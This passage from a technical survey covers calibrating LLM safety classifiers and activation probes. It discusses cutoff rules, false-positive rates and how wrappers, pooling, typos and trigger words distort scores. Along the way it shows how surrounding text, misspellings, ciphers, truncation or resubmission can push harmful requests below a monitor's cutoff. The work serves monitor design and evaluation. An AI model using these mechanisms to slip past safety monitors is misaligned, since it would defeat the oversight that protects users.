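An operator who recalibrates often or runs many cutoffs may reasonably care about the average. An operator who sets one cutoff and keeps it for months has more reason to accept the certified version's lower recall.

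The certified rule is also equivalent to a Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact binomial limit used for the intervals in the previous section. For k false flags among n inputs, the upper limit is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The certified rule uses the largest k for which this limit is at most α. This k depends only on n, α and δ, so the operator can fix it before seeing any scores. An operator who instead tries many cutoffs and keeps the best one generally has to correct for the number tried.

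*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used such a correction for an image classifier that can either answer or abstain. The method bounds the error rate among accepted answers, not the FPR, but the binomial calculation is the same. Gogulapati fixed 315 combinations of score, cutoff and calibration size in advance and divided the 5% chance of a wrong certification equally among them. Certifying a 5% error limit with no observed errors then takes 171 accepted examples instead of 59. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no qualifying cutoff. With 1,000, one of the better scores accepted 84.8% of test images with an observed error rate of 2.05%. Certified cutoffs normally have error rates well below the limit, and this gap doesn't mean that the operator can safely lower the cutoff.

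### What the calibration set has to represent

All these rules assume that future benign inputs come from the same population as the calibration inputs. Gao notes that the certified version also requires independent calibration inputs, because its guarantee is about one particular cutoff. If the population changes, none of the guarantees hold, however large the calibration set. Gao set two monitors to a 10% false-alarm limit on a benchmark where agents encounter instructions planted in a tool's output, and their false-alarm rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%.

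Operators should calibrate the cutoff on the unit that a false flag harms, such as a whole conversation or task. If a monitor checks each step of an agent's task with an FPR of 5%, and errors at different steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a guard model that rechecks a reply after every sentence. At a cutoff of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of benign replies. An operator can account for repeated checks by taking the highest score in each benign conversation or task and applying the quantile rule to those scores. The sample size is then the number of conversations or tasks, not the number of messages or steps.

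A certified limit also applies only to the overall mixture of traffic, so the FPR for one group of users can be far higher. The stated confidence covers only one calibration. If an operator recalibrates ten times on fresh samples with 95% confidence each time, the chance that at least one of the ten cutoffs has an FPR above its limit can be 40%.

### A direct comparison with Youden's index

*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) compared the plain quantile rule with Youden's rule on the same scores. Its detector looks for machine-written text, not harmful requests, so a false positive is a human-written text labelled as machine-written. The detector adds a learned vector to the activations of the open language model Llama-3.1-8B as the model reads a text. The score measures whether the resulting activations point more towards the average for machine-written text or for human-written text.

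Liang and Li calculated both cutoffs on one calibration set, which mixed human-written texts with the output of four language models. They then applied the cutoffs to a separate test set for each model. The quantile rule had a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Source of machine-written text | FPR, Youden | FPR, quantile | Recall, Youden | Recall, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2% | 0.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
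| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Google PaLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Claude Instant | 0.2% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The quantile cutoff came close to its target on all four sets. The highest rate, 1.3%, could be due to chance, because a detector with a true FPR of 1% would flag at least 13 of 1,000 human-written texts about one time in five.

Youden's cutoff was stricter here, whereas in the two-normal model it flags 6.7% of benign inputs. The difference arises because this detector separates most human-written and machine-written texts almost completely, so the Youden cutoff can have a very low FPR. The rule does not control the FPR, and with more overlap it could have flagged far more human-written texts.

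The quantile rule produced more false positives than the Youden cutoff, and it raised recall by less than half a percentage point on three test sets and by 6.4 points on the PaLM set. If a harmful-input filter had the PaLM error rates and 0.1% of requests were harmful, switching from the Youden cutoff to the quantile cutoff would add about 94 false flags for each extra harmful request caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a missed harmful request.

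Liang and Li also prove a guarantee for their cutoff. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR differs from the target by at most

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)] + 1/n.

For 1,000 calibration texts and 95% confidence, this bound allows a difference of 4.4 percentage points, which is too large to be useful with a 1% target. Reducing the difference to half a point takes about 74,000 texts. The bound is loose because it covers every possible cutoff at once, while the certified rule needs a bound for only one rank.

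Measuring a very low FPR also takes enough data. The four test sets have 1,000 human-written texts each, so the lowest nonzero FPR that can be measured on each is 0.1%. Liang and Li also report recall at an FPR of 0.01%, which they estimate by interpolating between measured points. They checked this method on a larger collection with 21,686 human-written texts, where the interpolated and direct values differed by at most 0.09 points. But FPRs of about 0.005% can be measured directly on that collection, so the check doesn't show that interpolation works with only 1,000 texts. At an FPR of 0.01%, the detector's recall on the larger collection was 38.5%, and the cutoff depended on the two or three highest-scoring human-written texts.

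### WildChat calibration and production traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the cutoffs for several of Anthropic's classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then reported how often each system refused production queries.

| System | Part calibrated to flag 0.1% of WildChat | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | The classifiers | 0.073% |
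| One classifier that reads each reply with its prompt | The classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage only | 0.036% |

All three systems refused a smaller share of production traffic than their targets allowed. These rates include correct refusals, so they slightly overstate the share of false flags. The first two systems had the same target on the same public data, but one refused nearly twice as much production traffic as the other. They guarded different Claude models, so part of the gap may come from different users. WildChat was accurate enough for keeping refusals within the limit, but not for predicting the production rate.

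An FPR below the target is also a problem, because the classifier catches fewer harmful inputs. In the two-normal model, a cutoff with an FPR of 0.038% catches 36% of harmful inputs, compared with 46% at 0.1%. An operator with access to production traffic can recover this recall by correcting the cutoff on a sample of that traffic. The third system's low rate is harder to interpret, because its first stage passed on only about 10% of traffic.

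The later probe-based system escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage and flagged 0.05% in shadow deployment, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also calibrated several detectors to the same false-positive rate (FPR) on WildChat to compare their recall. The probe missed only slightly more attacks than a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged benign scientific requests more often. Detectors with equal FPRs on general conversation can therefore have different FPRs on the harmless requests closest to the boundary. An operator whose users include many scientists should add such requests to the calibration set or apply a separate limit to them.

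### Harmful inputs in the benign set

A sample of real traffic may contain some harmful requests, which inflate the measured FPR as the mislabelled examples in the previous section did. If they make up a share ε of the sample, they contribute ε × recall to the measured FPR. The quantile rule sets this inflated rate equal to α, so it places the cutoff too high.

For a limit of 0.1%, the two-normal model gives:

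| Harmful share of the "benign" set | Cutoff | True FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 3.24 | 0.06% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 3.88 | 0.005% | 19% |
| 1% | 4.29 | 0.001% | 10% |

The error means that fewer harmless requests are flagged but more harmful ones get through. A better detector can't fix this, because ε × recall can't exceed α. Recall is therefore at most α/ε, which is 10% in the last row even for a detector that separates the two groups perfectly. An operator who tracks only the number of flags would see exactly the expected rate.

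Harmful inputs in the benign traffic matter only if they are the kind the classifier is meant to detect. The Anthropic classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are probably rare topics in public chat logs. Abusive language or ordinary cybercrime could be much more common in the same logs, which would matter for a classifier that detects them.

Removing harmful conversations from the sample takes little labelling, because only the highest scores affect the cutoff. With 10,000 conversations and a limit of 0.1%, the cutoff lies near the eleventh-highest score, so reviewing the top fifty would usually be enough. The operator removes the harmful ones and recalculates the cutoff. Automatically removing every high-scoring conversation would defeat the purpose, because the cutoff has to account for the benign ones among them. The operator should hide the scores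 from reviewers and mix in some low-scoring conversations.

### Polarised scores

A strict cutoff works only if the detector ranks its most suspicious inputs, but some guard models give nearly all of them the same score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 benign inputs and 80% of harmful inputs score 1, and all others score 0. Flagging every input that scores 1 catches 80% of the harmful inputs, but the FPR is 10%. To keep the FPR at or below 1%, the operator would have to flag nothing.

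Liang and Li mention two ways of handling ties. The cautious one places the cutoff above the whole tied group, which here means flagging nothing. The other flags tied inputs at random. Flagging one in ten of them would give an FPR of 1% but reduce recall from 80% to 8%, and an attacker could resubmit a request until it passed.

Na found a loss of this size in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model for text and images that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were 0 or 1, and at an FPR of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The reasoning usually makes one answer almost certain before the model gives its verdict, which would explain the extreme scores. *Reasoning's Razor* also reported that reasoning can reduce recall at strict operating points.

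The usual benchmark score, F1, didn't reveal this problem. On harmful replies it was 76.6 for the reasoning guard and 77.3 for Na's ResponseGuard, which scores each reply in one pass without writing any reasoning. ResponseGuard's probabilities were also reasonably accurate, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Na reduced the gap to 1.5 points with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. Temperature scaling wouldn't help the reasoning guard at a strict cutoff, because it keeps scores in the same order and can't separate tied inputs.

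An operator with a polarised guard model can first check whether rounding caused the ties. Scores of 0.99991 and 0.99999 look the same to three decimal places, but the difference between the log-probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe" may still separate them. Averaging the verdict over several rounds of reasoning would probably help little. When Na resampled the reasoning, only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed, so most averages would still be 0 or 1. Na tested one reasoning guard, so the size of the loss may not apply to others. Plotting a few hundred benign scores before choosing a guard model would reveal the problem.

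### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Any detector can catch more harmful inputs by flagging more of everything, so recall should be compared at equal false-positive rates. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether monitors such as probes catch more harmful prompts than the model already refuses. For each model, they counted the benign prompts it refused, set each monitor's cutoff to flag the same number, and compared how many harmful prompts the monitor flagged with how many the model refused.

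The tests covered 15 open models and 38 ways of reading harm from activations. The 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts used wording that suggested the wrong class. For example, one harmful prompt presented a request about fraud as fraud prevention, and one benign prompt asked for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. The median model refused 4.5% of benign prompts and 32% of harmful ones.

| Detector | Median recall at the model's own refusal FPR |
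|---|---|
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Using activations from the end of the request, it caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused. Using activations from just before the reply, it caught more in 12 of the 15 models. But Mishra and colleagues show that activations at that later point largely reflect the model's decision about whether to refuse. Wording that persuades the model to answer therefore tends to lower the monitor's score too, so the monitor is a poor independent check.

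The size of that advantage is also uncertain. The study identified refusals by searching replies for set phrases, which missed many refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The model's real refusal rate was therefore higher than the rate used in the comparison. Each cutoff depended on only about 24 flagged benign prompts.

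The choice of benign prompts changed the result more than the choice of detector did. When the cutoff was matched on all benign prompts, the linear probe at the end of the request caught about 2 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. When the cutoff was matched only on harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, the probe caught 8 points fewer. When it was matched only on harmless requests with alarming words, the probe caught 47 points more. At that last cutoff, however, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models refused 4% of them.

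## Why formatting and wrapper text change a score

Applications often add text around a user's request before a classifier scores it. This wrapper text, such as a template, a system prompt or an attached file, can change the score. A formatting shift is a change in score caused by layout or wrapper text while the intent of the request stays the same.

Take the question "How do I reset the password on my router?" It can reach a classifier in at least five forms:

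- as a plain question
- inside a JSON object, a data format that surrounds text with braces, quotation marks and field names
- in a support-ticket template with headings such as "Incident" and "Steps to reproduce"
- after a system prompt, the application's standing instructions to the model, which can run to thousands of tokens
- beside a file of source code

The question is equally harmless in all five, but its score depends on how the detector combines tokens, which position it reads, and which words and layouts distinguished the two classes in its training data.

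### How pooling combines token scores

A probe that computes a value for every token has to combine, or pool, these values into one score. Mean pooling takes their average. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens with an average logit of +4. Alone, it gets a probability of 0.98. If an application adds 180 tokens that average −1, the score becomes

(20 × 4 + 180 × (−1)) / 200 = −0.5,

which is a probability of 0.38, and the request passes at the default cutoff of 0.5. Eighty such wrapper tokens are enough to bring the logit down to 0.

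Wrapper text can also raise the score of a harmless request. Suppose the router question has ten tokens that average −4, and the user attaches a 190-token script for testing network security that averages +0.5. The script raises the pooled logit to +0.28, so the classifier flags the question at the default cutoff.

This arithmetic works only if the request's token scores stay the same, which is true only if the wrapper comes after the request. In the language models discussed here, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A system prompt can therefore change the score of every token in the question that follows, and the same code file can have a different effect above the question than below it.

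Maximum pooling uses the highest-scoring token or short window of tokens, so benign text can't dilute a harmful passage. But each additional window is another opportunity for a false flag. If every window has a chance q of a false alarm and the windows are independent, an input with n windows has a chance of

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.1% for 100 windows and 63% for 100,000 windows. The router question fills only a few windows, so a long code file beside it would account for almost all of the risk.

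To keep the FPR at 0.1% for inputs with 100,000 windows, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 million per window. If window scores followed a normal distribution, the cutoff would have to rise from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the probe would miss more harmful requests of every length. Real windows overlap and code is repetitive, so false flags probably increase more slowly than the formula predicts. Even so, one maximum-pooling probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 82% of harmless prompts with very long code, compared with 1.1% of short ones.

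### Between the mean and the maximum

An exponential moving average goes through the text token by token and updates a running value:

new value = α × current logit + (1 − α) × previous value.

The highest running value becomes the score. A small α gives older tokens more influence, so a single unusual word has less effect. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested four values of α between 0.1 and 0.7 on biology and chemistry data, and detection got worse with each increase.

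A rolling mean averages the logits in each fixed-length window, and the highest average becomes the score. Attention pooling averages all tokens but gives each one a learned weight. In its simplest form, softmax pooling, the weight is proportional to e raised to the token's logit, so tokens with higher logits count for more.

The table applies these methods to the same made-up logits. The harmful request has 20 tokens at +4 and comes after wrapper tokens at −1. The last column shows results for a harmless text of 200 tokens, with one alarming word at +4 and everything else at −1. The moving averages start at the first token's logit.

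| Pooling method | Request alone | After 180 wrapper tokens | After 20,000 wrapper tokens | One alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Softmax | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| Highest 16-token mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.7 |
| Highest token | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

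With a cutoff at 0, only the slow moving average and the 16-token window catch the request in every setting without flagging the single word. They are less reliable in practice than in the table, because the table's wrapper tokens have no random variation. Both methods take a maximum over positions, so a false flag still becomes more likely as the input gets longer.

Softmax pooling works well with 180 wrapper tokens but not with 20,000. Each of the 20,000 has a tiny weight, but together they have 87% of the total. This may explain a discrepancy in the results of Kramár and colleagues. They write that attention pooling flags too much on long inputs, but their attention probe, trained on short prompts, flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks in long code.

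### Reading a single position

Some probes read only the activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole input. The wrapper determines which token comes last. In the plain router question it is the question mark, and in the JSON version it is a closing brace.

A chat model's template adds a marker that ends the turn, a token that names the assistant as the next speaker, and often a line break after the user's text. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares these positions for a probe that predicts which tasks a model prefers, not whether a request is harmful. On Gemma 3, the three positions performed almost equally well, and all did better than an average over the task's tokens. Several positions can therefore carry the information a probe needs, but a probe trained at one position may give quite different scores at another,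 even if a new probe trained there would work just as well.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI use templates that end in very different places. In the plain version, the passage "Bob punches Joe" is a user message, and the text ends there. In another version, an instruction to check for violence comes before the passage, and a yes-or-no question and the opening of the assistant's turn come after it. A last-token probe then reads the model's activations just as the model is about to answer that question. A cutoff from the first version has no clear meaning in the second, even though the passage is the same.

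Even a small edit can change the activations if it is close to the position the probe reads. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys in 100 ordinary prompts and compared the activations of three open models with and without the typos. At the mistyped token, the activations rotated by 43° to 56° on average. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of this effect remained.

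For Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured the rotation at the last token of the user's turn:

| Edit | Distance from the last token | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Question mark replaced by a full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by a slash | 1 token | 26.4° |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° |

Changing the router question's final punctuation mark to a slash could move the activations three quarters as far as asking about something else would. How far the activations rotate doesn't by itself determine the change in score, because a linear probe's score changes only when the activations move along the probe's direction.

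David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 public datasets, then added about three typos to each test prompt, mostly near the end. Recall at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. They measured both recall figures at a true FPR of 1%, so resetting the cutoff on the edited prompts wouldn't recover the loss. Harmful prompts dropped below the cutoff more readily than benign ones rose above it.

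A small neural network that read the same position lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe. Probes that used attention or maximum pooling over the whole message lost only 0.5 points, so the loss came from reading a single position rather than from using a simple classifier. Pooling helped less when David and colleagues misspelled every second word. Attention and maximum pooling lost about 4 points, the single-position probe lost 7, and a neural network with mean pooling lost 17. That much misspelling is unusual, and David and colleagues tested the probes on only one language model.

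Fixed wrapper text can also make a score more stable. David and colleagues added the same 30 or so tokens after every user message and trained a new probe to read the end of this suffix. The original typing errors then lowered recall by only 0.6 points, because they were further from the position the probe read.

The wording of such a suffix matters. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested several suffixes on datasets held out from the probe's training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, a reminder to read the message carefully lowered mean AUC by only 0.4 points, but AUC rose on two datasets and fell from 83 to 63 on another. A suffix that asked the model to classify the message raised mean AUC by almost 4 points, even when the only labels it offered were "A" and "B". David and Fomin evidently trained a new probe for each suffix, so their results don't show how a fixed probe's scores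 would change if a developer changed the text after the user's message. Both the scale and the order of the scores could change.

A score taken at a single token can also be unstable within one text. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks harm probe scores through a model's written reasoning and reports that the average and maximum over tokens stayed stable, while the last-token score did not.

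### Trigger words and instruction-like phrasing

A probe can learn to use any feature that separates the two classes in its training data, even one unrelated to harm. In an extreme example, final punctuation alone separated the AdvBench prompts from the Alpaca prompts almost perfectly. If most harmful training examples are short demands for instructions, the probe may learn to give any demand for instructions a high score. A support-ticket template with the headings "Attack vector" and "Steps to reproduce" would then raise the score of every question inside it.

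In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for such shortcuts with last-token probes. Probes trained on one harmful and one benign dataset correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same datasets, but did far worse on harmful prompts from other collections. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained on a set of forbidden questions, caught none of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually reached 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so high accuracy there didn't require any understanding of harm.

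Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes passed only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts and flagged the rest. Next, GPT-4o rewrote some of the harmless prompts in different sentence patterns. On three models, the results were:

| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmless version passed | Passed after rewording |
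|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 24% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 25% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 21% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 21% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 26% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 37% | 100% |

The rewording preserved the harmless meaning, so the large difference is strong evidence that phrasing influenced the probes. Single alarming words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain such words, such as how to kill a Python process.

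When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly, the models classified at least 96% of the original harmful and benign prompts correctly, so they could detect the harm even though the probes had learned to rely on something simpler. The probes may still contain some information about harm. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at each classifier's own boundary, and a harmful original may have scored higher than its harmless copy even when both fell on the same side. The benign training data also came from only one collection at a time, so the probes saw few harmless examples in the style of the harmful ones.

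More varied benign training data should reduce the problem, though it may not remove it. He and colleagues found that probes for biological and chemical weapons raised false alarms even when their training data included many harmless scientific conversations. They attribute these partly to pooling methods that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result.

To test this, He and colleagues combined about 64 alarming biology terms with 12 harmless settings, including crossword clues, email rewrites and code comments. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a request for each combination, and a second model rated how suspicious each request looked. The test set contained the 448 requests given the lowest rating. Every probe had a lower AUC on this set than on the ordinary biology tests. The AUC of a fine-tuned language-model classifier fell by a similar amount, so replacing a probe with a guard model doesn't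 necessarily solve the problem.

In one example, an earlier probe flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease, but a new probe from He and colleagues didn't. The new probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of relying mainly on the highest, and its training penalises isolated peaks in harmless text. But most of the probes still flagged questions about a video game in which the player spreads a virus.

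The choice of benign text also greatly affected a probe that uses the highest attention-weighted window. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC with a logarithmic FPR axis was 93% when the benign inputs were general chats, but only 20% on a set of biology conversations. The new probe scored 96% and 68%. The harmful inputs also differed between the two sets, so vocabulary may not explain the whole drop.

A probe can respond correctly to intent and still have no good cutoff if topic and wording affect the score more. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares harmful requests with harmless ones on the same material and finds that a harmful request can score higher than its harmless partner while the scores of different pairs overlap. Suppose a harmless question about locks scores 0.2 and a harmful one 0.5, while a harmless question about malware scores 0.7 and a harmful one 0.9. The probe ranks each pair correctly,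 but any cutoff low enough to catch both harmful questions also flags the harmless malware question. A wrapper that adds 0.5 to the score of every request inside it can have the same effect as a change of topic.

### What a guard model reads

A guard model reads the request inside a classification prompt, so it processes two layers of wrapper text. Changing the wording of that prompt can change the probability of each answer. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their Gemini classifier and found no significant improvement in total error, though the scores of individual requests could still have changed.

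Wrapper text can also compete with the guard model's instructions. Suppose the application wraps the router question in a request to reply only in JSON. The guard model might then give more probability to an opening brace and less to both of its normal answers:

| First token of the answer | Without the JSON instruction | With the JSON instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "safe" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
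| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| "unsafe" as a share of the two labels | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a cutoff of 0.25, an operator who uses the raw probability of "unsafe" would flag the first version and pass the second. Dividing by the sum of the two labels' probabilities, as Granite Guardian does, removes this shift. It doesn't help if the wrapper changes the ratio between the two probabilities.

The chat template marks which text comes from the user, which comes from the assistant and where the classification instructions end. Tillman and Mossing converted conversations to plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant" and marked the end of the passage with an ordinary text tag. A support ticket may contain a transcript with the same labels, and a code file may contain the same tag. The guard model could then classify the wrong message or mistake part of the file for its own instructions.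 A fine-tuned guard model may also be less accurate if the operator's software uses a different template from the one it was trained on.

Truncation can remove the user's request. Suppose a guard model accepts up to 8,000 tokens, its classification prompt takes up 1,000, and the user places a 10,000-token code file before the router question. If the software keeps the first 7,000 tokens of the input, the guard model never receives the question and would give the same score if the user had asked for ransomware instead. Keeping the last 7,000 tokens preserves the question but could drop a harmful instruction at the top of the file. If the software shortens the assembled prompt instead of the user's input, it may cut the definitions of the unsafe categories.

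An operator can avoid truncation by splitting the input into pieces and using the highest score, but the FPR then rises with the number of pieces, as it does with maximum pooling. If each piece has an FPR of 0.1% and errors are independent, an input of 20 pieces has an FPR of about 2%.

### What a uniform shift does to error rates

Changing the layout can easily shift a score by a large amount relative to the normal spread of benign scores. Suppose the router question's ten tokens average −4, and its JSON version adds ten tokens of braces, quotation marks and field names that average −1. With mean pooling, the logit rises from −4 to −2.5, which is a shift of one standard deviation if benign logits have a standard deviation of 1.5.

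In the two-normal model, the effect of such a shift depends heavily on the cutoff. The table shows the effect of a wrapper that raises all benign scores by one standard deviation or lowers all harmful scores by the same amount.

| Cutoff | Original FPR | FPR if benign scores rise by 1 | Multiple | Original recall | Recall if harmful scores fall by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 31% | 4.6 | 93% | 69% |
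| 2.33 | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 | 75% | 37% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 | 46% | 14% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 | 24% | 4% |

The stricter the cutoff, the larger the multiple, because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further into its tail. At a score c, the shifted benign density is e^(c − 0.5) times the original density, a factor of 2.7 at 1.5 and about 13 at 3.09. The FPR increases by even more, since it includes higher scores, where the factor is larger. Even a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation more than doubles the FPR at the 0.1% cutoff, from 0.1% to 0.23%.

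The increase in false flags is larger in absolute terms at looser cutoffs. A service with a million benign requests a day would get about 242,000 more at the midpoint and about 17,000 more at the 0.1% cutoff. But an operator who chose the 0.1% cutoff probably planned for 1,000 false flags a day and would get about 18,000 instead.

If both classes shift by the same amount, AUC stays at 0.983. If only the benign scores rise by one standard deviation, or only the harmful scores fall by one, the distance between the means drops from 3 standard deviations to 2 and AUC falls to 0.921. An operator can undo a shared shift by moving the cutoff by the same amount, but no cutoff can restore both original error rates once the classes have moved closer together.

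Mean pooling produces a third pattern. The ten JSON tokens that raise the router question's score from −4 to −2.5 lower the score of an equally long harmful request from +4 to +1.5. If all requests had the same length and wrapper, their order and the AUC would stay the same, but the gap between the two groups would shrink by half. Real requests vary in length, and a wrapper dilutes short ones more than long ones, so their order can change.

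AUC can also fall when an operator pools requests in different formats, even if AUC is good within each format. Suppose half of all requests arrive in a wrapper that raises every score, harmful or benign, by one standard deviation. AUC is 0.983 within each format but 0.971 for all requests together, because some wrapped benign requests outscore unwrapped harmful ones. The operator could recover the original error rates by setting a separate cutoff for each format.

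A shift in a small part of the traffic can account for most false flags without changing the overall rate much. If the wrapper affects 10% of benign requests, the overall FPR at the 0.1% cutoff rises to 0.27%. The wrapped requests have an FPR of 1.8% and produce two thirds of the false flags.

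## Measured effects on error rates

Many studies have tested detectors on unfamiliar inputs, but few isolate the effect of formatting. These inputs can differ from familiar ones in layout alone, in the benign text around the same request, or in topic and source. The largest measured effects come from added text and new sources, but there is little evidence on layout alone.

A study can isolate the effect of formatting on error rates if it tests the classifier on the same requests in both formats, includes both harmful and harmless requests, and uses a threshold chosen beforehand. Most studies miss at least one of these conditions, so they support only limited conclusions about formatting.

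### Layout changes with the content fixed

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) compared the miss rates and false positive rates of four open models that label responses as safe or unsafe (WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and a HarmBench classifier) across different styles of text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which examines how reliably such models measure jailbreaks, counts it among the works that found that minor changes in style can substantially raise miss rates. This is a good reason to test a safety classifier on restyled text, but it doesn't predict the effect of a JSON wrapper or a chat template. Restyling usually changes some of the wording too, and these models were judging responses, not requests.

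A small experiment in *The Entanglement Wall* comes closer to changing only the layout. It inserted spaces or underscores into 151 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. A probe on Qwen 2.5 32B scored every version, and the model itself had to pick the harmful request in each pair, shown in both orders.

| Version | AUC of the probe | Pairs the model judged correctly in both orders |
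|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.824 | 144 of 151 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.732 | 146 of 151 |
| Underscores inserted | 0.721 | 144 of 151 |

The model still recognised the harmful requests, but the probe separated them less well. In the two-normal model, these AUCs correspond to means 1.3 standard deviations apart before the edit and about 0.85 after it. A cutoff was also set from the original harmful scores. In 135 pairs, the model judged the pair correctly before and after the edit, and the harmful request had originally scored above the cutoff. The inserted spaces pushed 50 of those 135 requests below the cutoff, and underscores pushed 45 of 135 below it.

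Part of this loss may come from truncation rather than layout, because the probe read only the first 64 tokens and the insertions made every request longer than that. Editing function words, a partial control for length and tokenisation, left AUC almost unchanged at 0.821. By the study's criteria, the loss was material for a probe that read the last token, but not for one that pooled tokens by maximum or mean. The counts of 50 and 45 cover only harmful requests, so they do not measure false flags.

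In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited a harmfulness score computed from attention patterns inside language models. In one test they made a far more drastic change, encoding prompts in base64 or with simple letter-substitution ciphers. This changes every word on the surface, but a reader who knows the code can recover the text.

When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the harmfulness score still had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89. But a simple measure of character variety that used no language model reached at least 0.997 on the same comparison, because it could tell encoded text from plain text. When they encoded both classes, the harmfulness score's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. A test that reformats only the harmful prompts can therefore make a detector look robust when it has only detected the format. These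 ciphers are much harder for a model to read than JSON or Markdown, so this result doesn't suggest that ordinary layouts would also reduce the score to chance.

David and colleagues introduced typing errors, which are a more realistic edit. But they reset the cutoff for the edited prompts before measuring recall, so their results don't show what recall would have been at a fixed cutoff.

### Trigger words are not layout

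Tests of over-defence, meaning false flags on harmless prompts that look suspicious, can seem to measure formatting but usually measure wording. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced one such test, NotInject, for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes. Its developers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary inputs, then calculated

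Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is a word's rank in the benign collection and R_m its rank in the malicious one. A word that ranks 20th among attacks and 2,000th in ordinary text has a difference of 1,980 and becomes a candidate trigger word. After filtering the candidates, the developers had language models write harmless prompts around the remaining words.

*Safety Reconstructed* gives the share of these harmless prompts that several guard models flagged. LLaDA-Guard is the guard model that the paper itself proposes.

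| Guard model | FPR with one trigger word | FPR with three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.88% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |

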